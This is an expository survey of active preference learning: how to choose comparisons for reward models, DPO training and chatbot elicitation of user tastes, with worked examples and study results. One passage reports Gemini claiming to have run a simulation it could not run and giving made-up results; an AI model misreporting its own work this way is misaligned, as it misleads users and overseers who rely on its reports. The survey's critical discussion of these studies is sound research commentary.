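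Suppose we can collect two answers, and two people have ten comparisons each. The predictions for Xenia all have an error of 0.3, so her utility is 0.70. Yusuf's predictions are perfect except for two with an error of 0.6, so his utility is 0.88.

| Rule | Who answers | Xenia | Yusuf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | Nobody | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Highest average (ρ = 1) | Yusuf, twice | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
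| Favour low utility (ρ = −5) | Xenia, twice | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Choosing the highest average leaves the predictions about Xenia unchanged, even though they represent her worse. The errors in those predictions are spread across many comparisons, so correcting any one of them achieves less.

Ding and colleagues tested their method on simulated people from several regions, buying answers to 20% of the comparisons. The target group was a random tenth of the people. For the African profiles, the utilities, as percentages, were:

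| How the system chose | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Highest average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Target weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring the target group did little harm to everyone else in this test. Doubling the group's weight without lowering ρ had a larger effect. The group then received over a third of the budget and its utility rose by 9 to 10 points across the four main regions, but average utility and the utility of the lowest tenth fell.

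With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth by less than 0.3 points, probably because maximising the average already sends many questions to people whose predictions are poor, so cases like Xenia's were uncommon. Changing the priorities also made little difference after training. In two regions, it moved each measure of the trained model's accuracy by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data, while the method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

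The scoring can favor questions that people answer at random, a weakness that expected information gain avoids. If someone is indifferent between two replies and every model predicts 50%, asking them scores 0.25, the expected error that their answer removes. That is about five times the score of a comparison on which every model predicts 95%. The tests couldn't detect this problem because they treated every recorded answer as the truth.

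Maximising an average, even a weighted one, also does not ensure that we learn enough about each group. Ding and colleagues give an example with two people, whose utilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and a budget for one answer. The average is highest if the second person answers. But if the application needs perfect labels for the first person and can tolerate 0.4 for the second, only asking the first person meets the requirement.

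They prove that if the budget can meet every group's minimum, there are group weights for which some optimal choice meets them all. The proof suggests a simpler procedure than tuning weights. This procedure first collects the fewest answers that bring each group to its minimum, starting with the group's largest errors, and then uses the rest of the budget on the largest remaining errors in any group.

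In practice, nobody knows the model's errors before collecting people's answers, so Ding and colleagues estimate them by comparing the model's predictions with those of three other AI models. If all four models misjudge a group in the same way, the estimated errors for that group will be small and it will get few questions. A designer could check for this by first collecting a small random sample of real answers from every group.

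## Choosing comparisons to train language models

The labels in Ding and colleagues' tests went on to train language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and developers have two main ways to change those probabilities with comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and treats the reward of a response as

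b × ln(probability of the response now / its probability before training)

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the language model until these implied rewards predict people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

Those choices are noisy. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that labellers agree 60% to 75% of the time. If the labellers all had the same preferences and erred independently, each would be wrong 15% to 28% of the time, and a comparison whose two answers were equally likely beforehand would yield only 0.15 to 0.40 bits. Evidence is mixed on whether choosing comparisons carefully saves a lot of labour, though it should when each answer provides so little information.

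### An early warning

Christiano and colleagues chose their queries actively in 2017. Each reward model in an ensemble predicted which of two clips the person would prefer, and the system asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This comes close to expected information gain. If p is one member's probability that the person picks the first clip, and p̄ is the average over the members, then

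variance of p = p̄(1 − p̄) − average of p(1 − p)

This has the same form as information gain, with p(1 − p) in place of the entropy. It is also zero for a pair that every member considers a tie.

This rule performed worse than random selection on some tasks. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and named value of information as the ideal, but left that for later work. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation written to explain the mixed results, found that whether active selection beats random selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and the task.

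Choosing informative comparisons still brings only small gains in simulated control tasks. In *LEMUR* (2026), a sampler that picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed did only modestly better than uniform sampling. The amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered much more than which clips the sampler picked.

### How a batch fills up with near-copies

Melo and colleagues applied information gain to a reward model for text. They used a *frozen* language model, whose parameters no longer change, to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers called *features*. Several small networks on top, called *adapters*, turned the features into rewards and served as the ensemble for estimating the gain. Each adapter has only a few million parameters, and the system can compute the features once and store them, so the method was practical on a single graphics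 processor, even with a language model of 140 billion parameters.

In one test, a system selected from 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then received the recorded human choice for each comparison it selected. Plain information gain did no better than random selection, which agrees with the result of an earlier attempt by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in 2022.

Melo and colleagues blame this partly on poor estimates of uncertainty and partly on selecting comparisons in batches, which the system does because retraining after every answer would be far too slow. The formula scores each comparison as if it were the only one. If one pair of summaries scores highly, so will other pairs of summaries of the same post, and the system selects several of them.

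Suppose two comparisons test the same unknown preference, the system considers both answers to each equally likely, and people err 10% of the time. Either comparison alone gains 0.53 bits. Together they gain 0.74 bits, not the 1.06 that adding their separate scores would suggest. The second adds only 0.21 bits, so an unrelated comparison that gains 0.3 bits would be a better use of the labeller's time. A system that asked one question at a time would avoid this error by rescoring the second comparison after the first answer.

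The exact remedy is to compute the gain of the whole batch. That means considering every combination of answers, and a batch of 50 comparisons has about a million billion combinations. Melo and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, which they call BAL-PM. It selects the comparison with the highest value of

information gain + λ × spread of the selected prompts

where λ sets the balance. The second term estimates the entropy of the selected prompts in the space of features. It is higher for a prompt that lies far from other prompts, and falls as the system selects more of that prompt's neighbours. The system leaves the information gains unchanged while it fills a batch and updates only the count of neighbours, which takes very little computation.

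Plain information gain typically selected batches in which about 70% of the prompts were distinct, while BAL-PM selected only distinct prompts in each batch for almost all of training. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices on new Reddit summaries equally well, and about 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on. Plain information gain also beat random selection on the news articles, though BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. The reduction in labels on Reddit posts was 31% to 33% with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

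These are good results, and the labels came from real people. But the comparison measures how well a reward model predicts choices, and Melo and colleagues did not use that model to train a language model. They also warn that the diversity term may favour nonsensical prompts if those are widely scattered in feature space. Information gain had a similar problem with outlying examples, and adding diversity could make it worse.

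### Measuring information in the last layer

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, avoid the ensemble. The final layer of a reward model is just a weighted sum of features, so they treat the features as given and ask which comparisons would best measure the weights. For a set of comparisons, the *Fisher information* is

sum of p(1 − p) × Δ Δᵀ

where Δ is the list of differences in features between the two responses and p is the model's predicted probability of the first winning. With one feature, each term is the d² × P × (1 − P) from the product surveys. With many features, the sum is a matrix, and the method selects the comparisons that make its determinant as large as possible. This is the same D-optimality that survey designers use.

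The connection to information gain is close. If the belief about the weights is roughly bell-shaped, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance, and a single comparison gains approximately

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) × v)

bits, where v is the variance of the system's belief about the difference in reward. With v equal to 4, a comparison gains 0.50 bits if the model predicts an even choice, and 0.13 if it predicts a 95% chance of one response winning. Shen and colleagues compare the second case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. But two nearly identical responses are no use either, because Δ is then close to zero and so is v. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws the same conclusion, that an informative comparison combines a large contrast in features with an uncertain outcome.

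The determinant also accounts for near-copies. Two unrelated comparisons worth 0.50 bits each gain 1 bit together, while two copies of the same comparison gain 0.79 bits. Searching every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues score each pair by roughly how much the determinant would fall if that pair were removed from the full set of candidates. A pair with many near-copies scores low because the copies provide much of the same information.

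Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness released by Anthropic. The Fisher-information rules varied less between runs and ranked responses more accurately than the others, including BatchBALD, a version of information gain designed for batches. Shen and colleagues suggest that treating only the last layer as uncertain is more robust than treating the whole network as uncertain. Smaller batches helped because the model could learn from each one before choosing the next. Letting the system compare responses to different prompts also helped.

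An existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the simulated labellers were probably more consistent than people. Like the kidney surveys, the method also can't detect a concern that the features leave out.

### Tests against random selection in 2026

Reward models are used to train language models, and the results are less encouraging when researchers test the trained language model itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied *online* DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new responses for a judge to compare. An AI judge, either a reward model or a general language model, supplied every label. The main measure was the *win rate*, how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before this training.

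Their active method first selects the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. Neither step measures expected information gain. A request for a poem produces varied responses even if everyone's taste in poems is well known, so the entropy of the responses doesn't measure uncertainty about preferences. A large difference in implied reward means that the model already confidently predicts which response a person will prefer, which usually makes the information gain small.

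With a model of 7 billion parameters and a general set of instructions, the average win rates were:

| AI judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Two of the actively trained models did slightly worse than the model they started from. Across all 27 combinations of model, judge and task, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as with random selection (9 seconds).

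That overhead is a strong objection when an AI judge supplies the labels almost for free, but it matters less if people supply them. About three extra minutes on one graphics processor would be worthwhile if the method meant asking a clinician fewer questions. In this study, however, the method did not reduce the number of labels needed.

Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B, a weak model, lost an average of 9.6 points on tests of general ability after random selection with one judge, and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its score changed by less than half a point. Llama-3.2-3B also did better on harmlessness with active selection under one judge, losing 0.9 points compared with 11.5 after random selection. But on general instructions with the same judge, it lost 9.4 points after active selection and gained 1.1 after random selection.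 Each average covers only three runs, so a single bad run can produce a difference of this size.

The collapses also show that a high win rate doesn't guarantee good responses. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses grew shorter until all 16 that the researchers sampled were empty, but its win rate was still above 70%.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. They explain the null result by saying that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, and that the models' responses are varied enough for a random sample to supply the rest. This is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out a poor selection rule as the cause.

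Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much more optimistic result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched what ordinary RLHF achieved with 200,000. Their system wrote responses to each prompt and used an ensemble's uncertainty about the rewards to help choose which ones to compare.

Choosing comparisons accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The baseline collected every label on responses from the original model, while the new system kept updating and compared its latest responses, which is known to help on its own. A small change to the new system's training signal also stopped performance from falling late in training. The simulated labeller was a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.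 Asghari and colleagues project that the reduction would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 they tested.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies the choice of pairs more directly. In simulations where the starting model put most of its probability on a few responses and the rewards differed only slightly, comparing the most likely responses worked badly, while choosing pairs for the information they provided led to much better final models. The simulated answers again followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the best case for a rule that relies on it.

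### Large gaps in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran the broadest comparison. For each prompt, 30 language models of very different abilities wrote a response, and a selection rule picked two of the 30 for an AI judge to compare. An ensemble estimated the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers used the resulting labels in two separate ways, to train a language model by DPO and to train a new reward model. The gains over the starting model, in points out of 100, were:

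| Rule | Pair it selects | After DPO | As a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that each look best in a random draw from the belief | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice and its most dangerous rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that looks best in a random draw and one that looks worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
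| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response and a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to expected information gain. It did worse than random selection for DPO. For the reward model it scored 1.9 points higher, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 2 points on that test as noise. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which come from research on finding the best option quickly, did worse than random selection on both measures. They found good responses but then compared them with each other.

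The rules designed to find a large gap did far better. A model trained by DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with these rules beat one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. Part of the advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of which responses an AI judge prefers. Without that test, double reverse Thompson sampling still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

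DeltaQwen needs no judge because it always treats the larger model's response as the better one. It had the highest score after DPO but produced the worst reward model, probably because it always compares the same two models and so gives the reward model little variety. It also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did better with those alternatives than with DPO, though only with large amounts of data. The two new rules that select for large gaps stayed near the top.

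### The case for near-ties

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun argue for nearly the opposite choice in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They want the reward model to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair. Once the system is confident that A beats B, learning how much better A is doesn't help with this. It should instead ask about pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which are often near-ties.

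For each pair, they compute an estimated gap in reward and a margin of error, and select the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest value of

margin of error + size of the estimated gap

Both methods select uncertain pairs, but one favors small gaps and the other favors large ones. The only other difference is how they compute the margin of error.

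Three pairs show how the rules differ. The information gains assume a bell-shaped belief whose standard deviation is half the margin of error, and a rationality coefficient of 1:

| Estimated gap | Margin of error | Information gain | Margin − gap | Margin + gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 bits | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.13 bits | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.004 bits | −3 | 5 |

Information gain and Zhao and Jun's rule both select the second pair, whose estimated gap is small but very uncertain. DeltaUCB selects the third. A rule that chose the smallest estimated gap would select the first, and the answer would provide almost no information. The argument for near-ties is therefore an argument for pairs in which either option could be better, which is much closer to information gain than it sounds.

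Their rule differs from information gain in one respect, which they illustrate with a simple case. Suppose a system must learn 100 unrelated preferences, of which 99 are clear and one is ten times weaker. A rule that keeps all the uncertainties equal uses as many queries on every preference as the weak one needs, or about 10,000 in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. A rule that stops asking about each preference once its direction is clear needs about 200.

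Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on recorded human choices from the Anthropic data, using a frozen model of 2 billion parameters and batches of 50 comparisons. Reward models trained with the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other rules. D-optimal selection started well and then levelled off, while asking about the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up. Each reward model also picked the best of eight new responses, and two AI judges preferred the picks made with Zhao and Jun's rule to those made with all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

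In a simulation, asking about near-ties failed badly. They all tested the same direction in the space of features, so the system neglected other directions. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve the language model trained with it.

### Why both could be right

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as one error, however close the two responses are. If two responses differ by 0.1 and the rationality coefficient is 1, people pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,600 independent answers to be reasonably sure which one is better. Yet hardly anyone would be disappointed if a chatbot gave the slightly worse response. As with the feeding robot's question about soup, a query can resolve real uncertainty about something that barely matters. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward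 model also needs to rank the responses below the best one. This is fair for a reward model with many uses, but it doesn't justify collecting hundreds of answers for each close pair.

The training method matters too, and a short calculation shows why near-ties suit DPO so badly. Let p be the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B, and q the probability that the language model's implied rewards give to that choice. If the labeller picks A, DPO pushes the model towards A with a strength proportional to 1 − q. If the labeller picks B, it pushes the other way with strength q. The average push is therefore

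p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

Before training, all the implied rewards are zero and q is 0.5 for every pair, so each label pushes the model with strength 0.5 toward the response it favors. These pushes average 0.45 when p is 0.95, because most of them agree, but only 0.05 when p is 0.55, because they mostly cancel. With p at 0.55, the model moves back and forth a good deal but changes little overall.

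Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, make a similar argument about prompts. "Are you an AI assistant?" gets much the same response every time, whereas a request for help with hacking might get either instructions or a refusal. They use a reward model to estimate how strongly preferences vary between responses to each prompt, and keep the prompts with the most variation. Training on the top 10% of a standard dataset gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. The difference is small, but it took a tenth of the labels. (Guo and colleagues describe those labels as human, but the dataset is UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI judge.)

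Taken literally, their supporting theorem implies that DPO could never start, because it limits the size of DPO's updates by the variation in the model's own implied preferences, which is zero before training. The calculation above supports the same intuition but avoids this problem because it also uses the labeller's preferences.

The average push may also explain why large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gaps with a separate ensemble and then trained a fresh language model, for which q was 0.5 on every pair. Oh and colleagues used the differences in reward implied by the language model they were training. At a difference of 3, q is already 0.95, so a label that agrees pushes with a strength of only 0.05. Their rule may have selected comparisons that the model had already learned. The candidate responses also differed.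 Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad responses to the same prompt, while one small model's responses are likely to be closer in quality.

A reward model updates in the same way, but near-ties are more useful to it. It has to score responses, so it helps to learn that two are equally good, and if the two have very different features, the tie shows how those features trade off. For DPO, a tie mostly means leaving the language model as it is. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it benefits from variety. This fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, in which random selection was much more competitive for training reward models than for DPO.

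Noise also affects the balance. If a judge always picked the better response, however small the gap, p would be 1 even for a near-tie, and every label would push DPO in the right direction. But people are least consistent on near-ties. Zhao and Jun allow for this in their theory by asking people to make the same comparison repeatedly and treating the answers as independent. However, people may just repeat their earlier answers, and the Anthropic data has only one label for each pair.

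AI models supplied the labels in most of these studies, so the results cannot show how people's error rates would change under each rule. The exceptions are the tests by Melo and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun, which used recorded human choices. In both, a rule that sought uncertain pairs beat random selection. Unlike plain information gain, the first rule also sought diversity, and the second also considered which winners were still in doubt. A modified form of information gain is therefore a reasonable choice for a reward model trained on human labels. For DPO, the evidence better supports choosing pairs with a large gap in quality, although almost all of that evidence comes from AI judges.

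## Chatbots that question a user about their tastes

In most cases so far, someone drew up the possible preferences and queries in advance, or at least chose the features that define them. A chatbot that recommends films has no such list. It can ask anything, and the user's taste might be "slow science fiction, as long as it ends happily". But a language model can write candidate tastes and questions, and predict how someone with a given taste would answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses these abilities to choose questions by expected information gain.

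### How BED-LLM chooses a question

They tried the method on the game 20 Questions, where a candidate is an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and on tastes in films, where a candidate is a paragraph about what someone likes and dislikes. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model writes a varied list of candidates that fit the conversation so far. The system adds the candidates left over from the previous turn.
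2. For each candidate, the language model estimates how likely that candidate was to give each of the user's earlier answers. If any of these probabilities is below 20%, the system discards the candidate. It treats the rest as equally likely.
3. The language model proposes 15 questions in the game, or 8 about films. All are yes-or-no or multiple-choice.
4. For every pairing of a question with a candidate, the language model gives a probability to each possible answer.
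5. From these predictions, the system estimates each question's expected information gain in the same way as the robots did, and asks the question with the highest estimate.

The first two steps make up for weaknesses in language models. When the researchers prompted a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the conversation, it mostly named the same few, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore prompts for the whole list at once. Models also produce names that contradict earlier information. GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after the conversation had established that the person was male, and the filter removed both.

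With language models, the two ways of writing expected information gain also no longer give the same number, because they are equal only when both use a single set of probabilities. If a language model first picks a celebrity and then predicts the answer, the combinations come out in different proportions than if it predicts the answer first and then picks a celebrity to match. Choudhury and colleagues start from the candidate and measure uncertainty in the answer, because a model can sensibly spread its probability over five possible answers but not over every possible paragraph. The reverse order did worse in 20 Questions, and with one model it took 41 hours to run the animal games, compared with two and a half hours for their order.

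The filter is much cruder than Bayes' rule. Suppose one candidate had a 90% chance of giving each of a user's three answers and another had a 30% chance. Bayes' rule would give the first a probability of 96%, but both pass the filter, so BED-LLM gives each 50%. The filter can also eliminate the correct profile. If the profile that describes a user perfectly gives 60% to one option and 10% to each of the other four, there is a 40% chance that the user's own answer eliminates it. It would survive five such questions only 8% of the time, though a similar profile might survive in its place. Real people's answers are often this hard to predict.

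### Why an unpredictable answer is a poor target

Several earlier systems assumed that each candidate fully determines the answer. The term that information gain subtracts, for the randomness left in the answer once the candidate is known, is then zero, and the rule becomes "ask the question whose answer is least predictable". Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century:

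| Question | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy, person known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the metal question is almost as unpredictable as the answer to the first one, but we would be just as unsure of it if we knew that the man was Barack Obama, so we would learn almost nothing about who he is by asking. A film chatbot that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers are might ask about the user's favourite ice cream. Computing the subtracted term requires no extra calls to the language model, because it uses the same predictions as the first term.

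The researchers tested six language models, mostly from 2024, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A separate copy of the model knew the target and answered the questions. Averaged over the six, the share of targets identified within 20 questions was:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for an informative question | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 33% | 29% | 18% |
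| BED-LLM's questions, but the model picks one by its own judgement | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM, choosing the least predictable answer | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

The subtracted term added about 10 to 20 percentage points, but the filter added far more. Without the filter, the method did no better overall than asking the model for a question. Careful selection helps little if the candidates already contradict what the user has said. BED-LLM kept its advantage when one model asked the questions and a different one answered them.

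### Two hundred simulated film fans

Tastes are vaguer than the fairly definite properties of animals. For the film study, Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model turn the ratings of each of 200 real users of the website MovieLens into a paragraph about that person's taste, without naming any films. A language model then played the user, answering questions from the paragraph, which the questioner never saw. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option, and recommended ten films after each answer. The model playing the user rated every recommendation from 1 to 5.

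The paper shows these ratings only as graphs. BED-LLM was ahead by the third question with every model, though its lead was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was on average no better than asking the model for a good question. The researchers also paired different models as questioner and user. BED-LLM's ratings held up, while those of plain prompting fell when Qwen2.5-72B asked the questions and GPT-4o-mini answered them.

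These results are encouraging, but the simulated users are unusually well suited to the method. Each has a fixed taste that fits into a paragraph, the same form as the questioner's candidates. The model playing the user also keeps no record of earlier questions, so its answers are independent given the profile, as Bayes' rule requires. A person remembers what they said, gets bored and may change their mind halfway through. The questioner is also predicting the answers of another language model. Using two different models is a useful check, but they learned from much of the same text and probably resemble each other more than either resembles a film fan.

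The ratings have a similar weakness. A film scores well if a language model rates it as a match for the written profile, and no person watches the film to check. The researchers could have hidden some of each MovieLens user's real ratings when writing the profile, then checked whether the system predicted them. That would at least have tested the final step against human judgement.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) made the only direct comparison here of simulated and real people, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 short biographies of invented people and had it answer as them. It imitated real participants well on which articles they would read and which email addresses a website should accept, but not on when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for testing a film chatbot, but they are a risky substitute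 for people in studies like the kidney surveys.

### Are the model's probabilities a sound belief?

BED-LLM treats a language model's probabilities as a belief that can be updated and measured. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether such probabilities obey the laws of probability. In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region at the end of October 2026. In another, it gave an 80% chance of at least 75%. These estimates are inconsistent, because controlling at least 75% of the region implies controlling at least 70%. In separate chats, the three models' answers broke such rules more than half the time on almost every type of comparison. Within a single chat, Gemini's answers did so in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one case out of 30.

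Separate chats are the more relevant test for BED-LLM because it requests each predicted answer separately. It does the arithmetic outside the language model, so its probabilities always add up, but they can still depend on the wording. For example, Gemini gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and a 10% chance of the toll reaching "four figures". A system that compares many questions will tend to pick wordings that happen to make the predictions look clear-cut.

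Filbry and colleagues then tested how well models update their beliefs. In 20 Questions, they compared each model's stated belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own predicted answers. Without written reasoning, the two diverged badly after a few questions. With it, Gemma 4 31B's stated beliefs stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions.

The researchers also created a task about identifying proteins, in which the model received every probability it needed. In one example, a measurement should have raised the probability of one protein to 96.7% and left another at 3.3%. Gemma gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered immediately, and the correct figures when it reasoned first. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini described running a simulation, which it could not do, and reported made-up results. When it was allowed to run code, it wrote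 a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer.

This progress may make much of the BED-LLM system unnecessary. Filbry and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2026 a single prompt, which told them to list up to ten possible animals and ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each question, and ask the best one. The models did as well with this prompt as with the full BED-LLM system, and sometimes better. This doesn't show that the rule itself is unnecessary, since the prompt told the models to apply it.

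None of these tests checks whether a model predicts people's answers correctly. The 20 Questions test measured updates against the model's own predictions, and in the protein task the researchers supplied the probabilities. A model could pass both tests while being badly wrong about how people talk about films. With current reasoning models, inaccurate predictions of people's answers are probably a bigger problem than faulty updating.

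### What happened with real people

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people for their study, which covered articles, email addresses and the theft of bread. Each person spent five minutes describing their preferences in one of several ways, then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements. Some participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were yes-or-no, open-ended or about invented examples. GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating their information gain.

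Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference for stolen bread could have been due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than having people label real articles. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

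So asking helps, but that study didn't test how to choose the questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, came closer. Their system, OPEN, uses GPT-4 for the language and a conventional Bayesian model for the belief:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
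2. The system represents a reader's taste as a weighted sum of these features. Its prior allows a wider range of weights for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers comparisons between two options with two features each, which gives 990 possible pairs, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question, with an invented article to illustrate each option.
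5. The system updates the weights using the standard answer model.

Between 39 and 48 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then made 15 choices between real *New York Times* articles. The researchers measured how much and how quickly predictions of these choices improved.

The most useful test used the Bayesian model for all predictions and varied only whether OPEN or GPT-4 chose the questions. Predictions improved more with OPEN's questions than with comparisons chosen by GPT-4 alone. OPEN also did better when the Bayesian model made the predictions than when GPT-4 made them from the same kind of conversation. The Bayesian model's advantage in prediction may have shrunk since, because reasoning has greatly improved how language models update on evidence.

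Predictions were also significantly worse in a version that showed people lists of features instead of a question in plain language. People had to work out what each option meant, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". When people ranked the ten features themselves, their rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their answers. This supports the old argument for comparisons, that people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it.

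Handa and colleagues found that information gain beat GPT-4's judgement, but they did not include random comparisons, so their study doesn't show whether it also beats chance. OPEN also depends on GPT-4's ranking of which features matter. The prior's spread for the lowest-ranked feature is at most a tenth of its spread for the highest-ranked one, so questions about the lowest-ranked feature have a low expected gain, even for a reader who cares about little else. If GPT-4 leaves a feature off the list, the system can't learn about it.

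### Questions that only seem clear-cut

The subtracted term in information gain is meant to penalize vague questions, and it does if the language model predicts uncertain answers to them. But BED-LLM predicts answers by giving a model a description of a person. If the description mentions a love of complex characters and the question is "Do you like films with real depth?", the model will probably predict "yes" with high confidence. An action fan might also say "yes", because hardly anyone claims to want shallow films.

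Suppose a chatbot is choosing between two questions and thinks its user is equally likely to be a drama lover or an action fan. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is the chance that a drama lover says "yes", and the second is the chance that an action fan does:

| Question | Predicted "yes" | Expected gain | Actual "yes" | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer thoughtful films to mindless action? | 95%, 5% | 0.71 bits | 95%, 70% | 0.09 bits |
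| Were most of the last five films you watched action films? | 20%, 85% | 0.33 bits | 20%, 85% | 0.33 bits |

The chatbot asks the leading question, which gives about a quarter as much information as the plain one. If the user says "yes", Bayes' rule with the predicted answers raises the probability of "drama lover" to 95%, when only 58% is justified. BED-LLM's filter goes further. The predicted chance of an action fan saying "yes" was only 5%, so the filter removes that profile completely. In this example, 70% of action fans would say "yes" to be polite, and the filter would remove their correct profile after that one answer.

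The film study could easily miss this problem, because its simulated users also answer by reading a description. A language model playing an action fan has no pride to protect and may well answer "no" to the leading question, just as the questioner predicted. The people in Li and colleagues' study gave less clear-cut answers. One replied "Sometimes" when GPT-4 asked whether they enjoyed articles about advances in science and technology.

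Making the system more cautious about every answer doesn't fix the choice of question. If the chatbot's model treated 20% of all answers as random, the expected gains would fall to 0.42 and 0.21 bits, and the chatbot would still ask the leading question. The system needs data on which questions people answer less clearly than the model predicts. A designer could collect this by putting a sample of generated questions to people who have also rated real films, then comparing their answers with the model's predictions. Offering "it depends" as an option would also help, provided the model learns from the same data how often people choose it.
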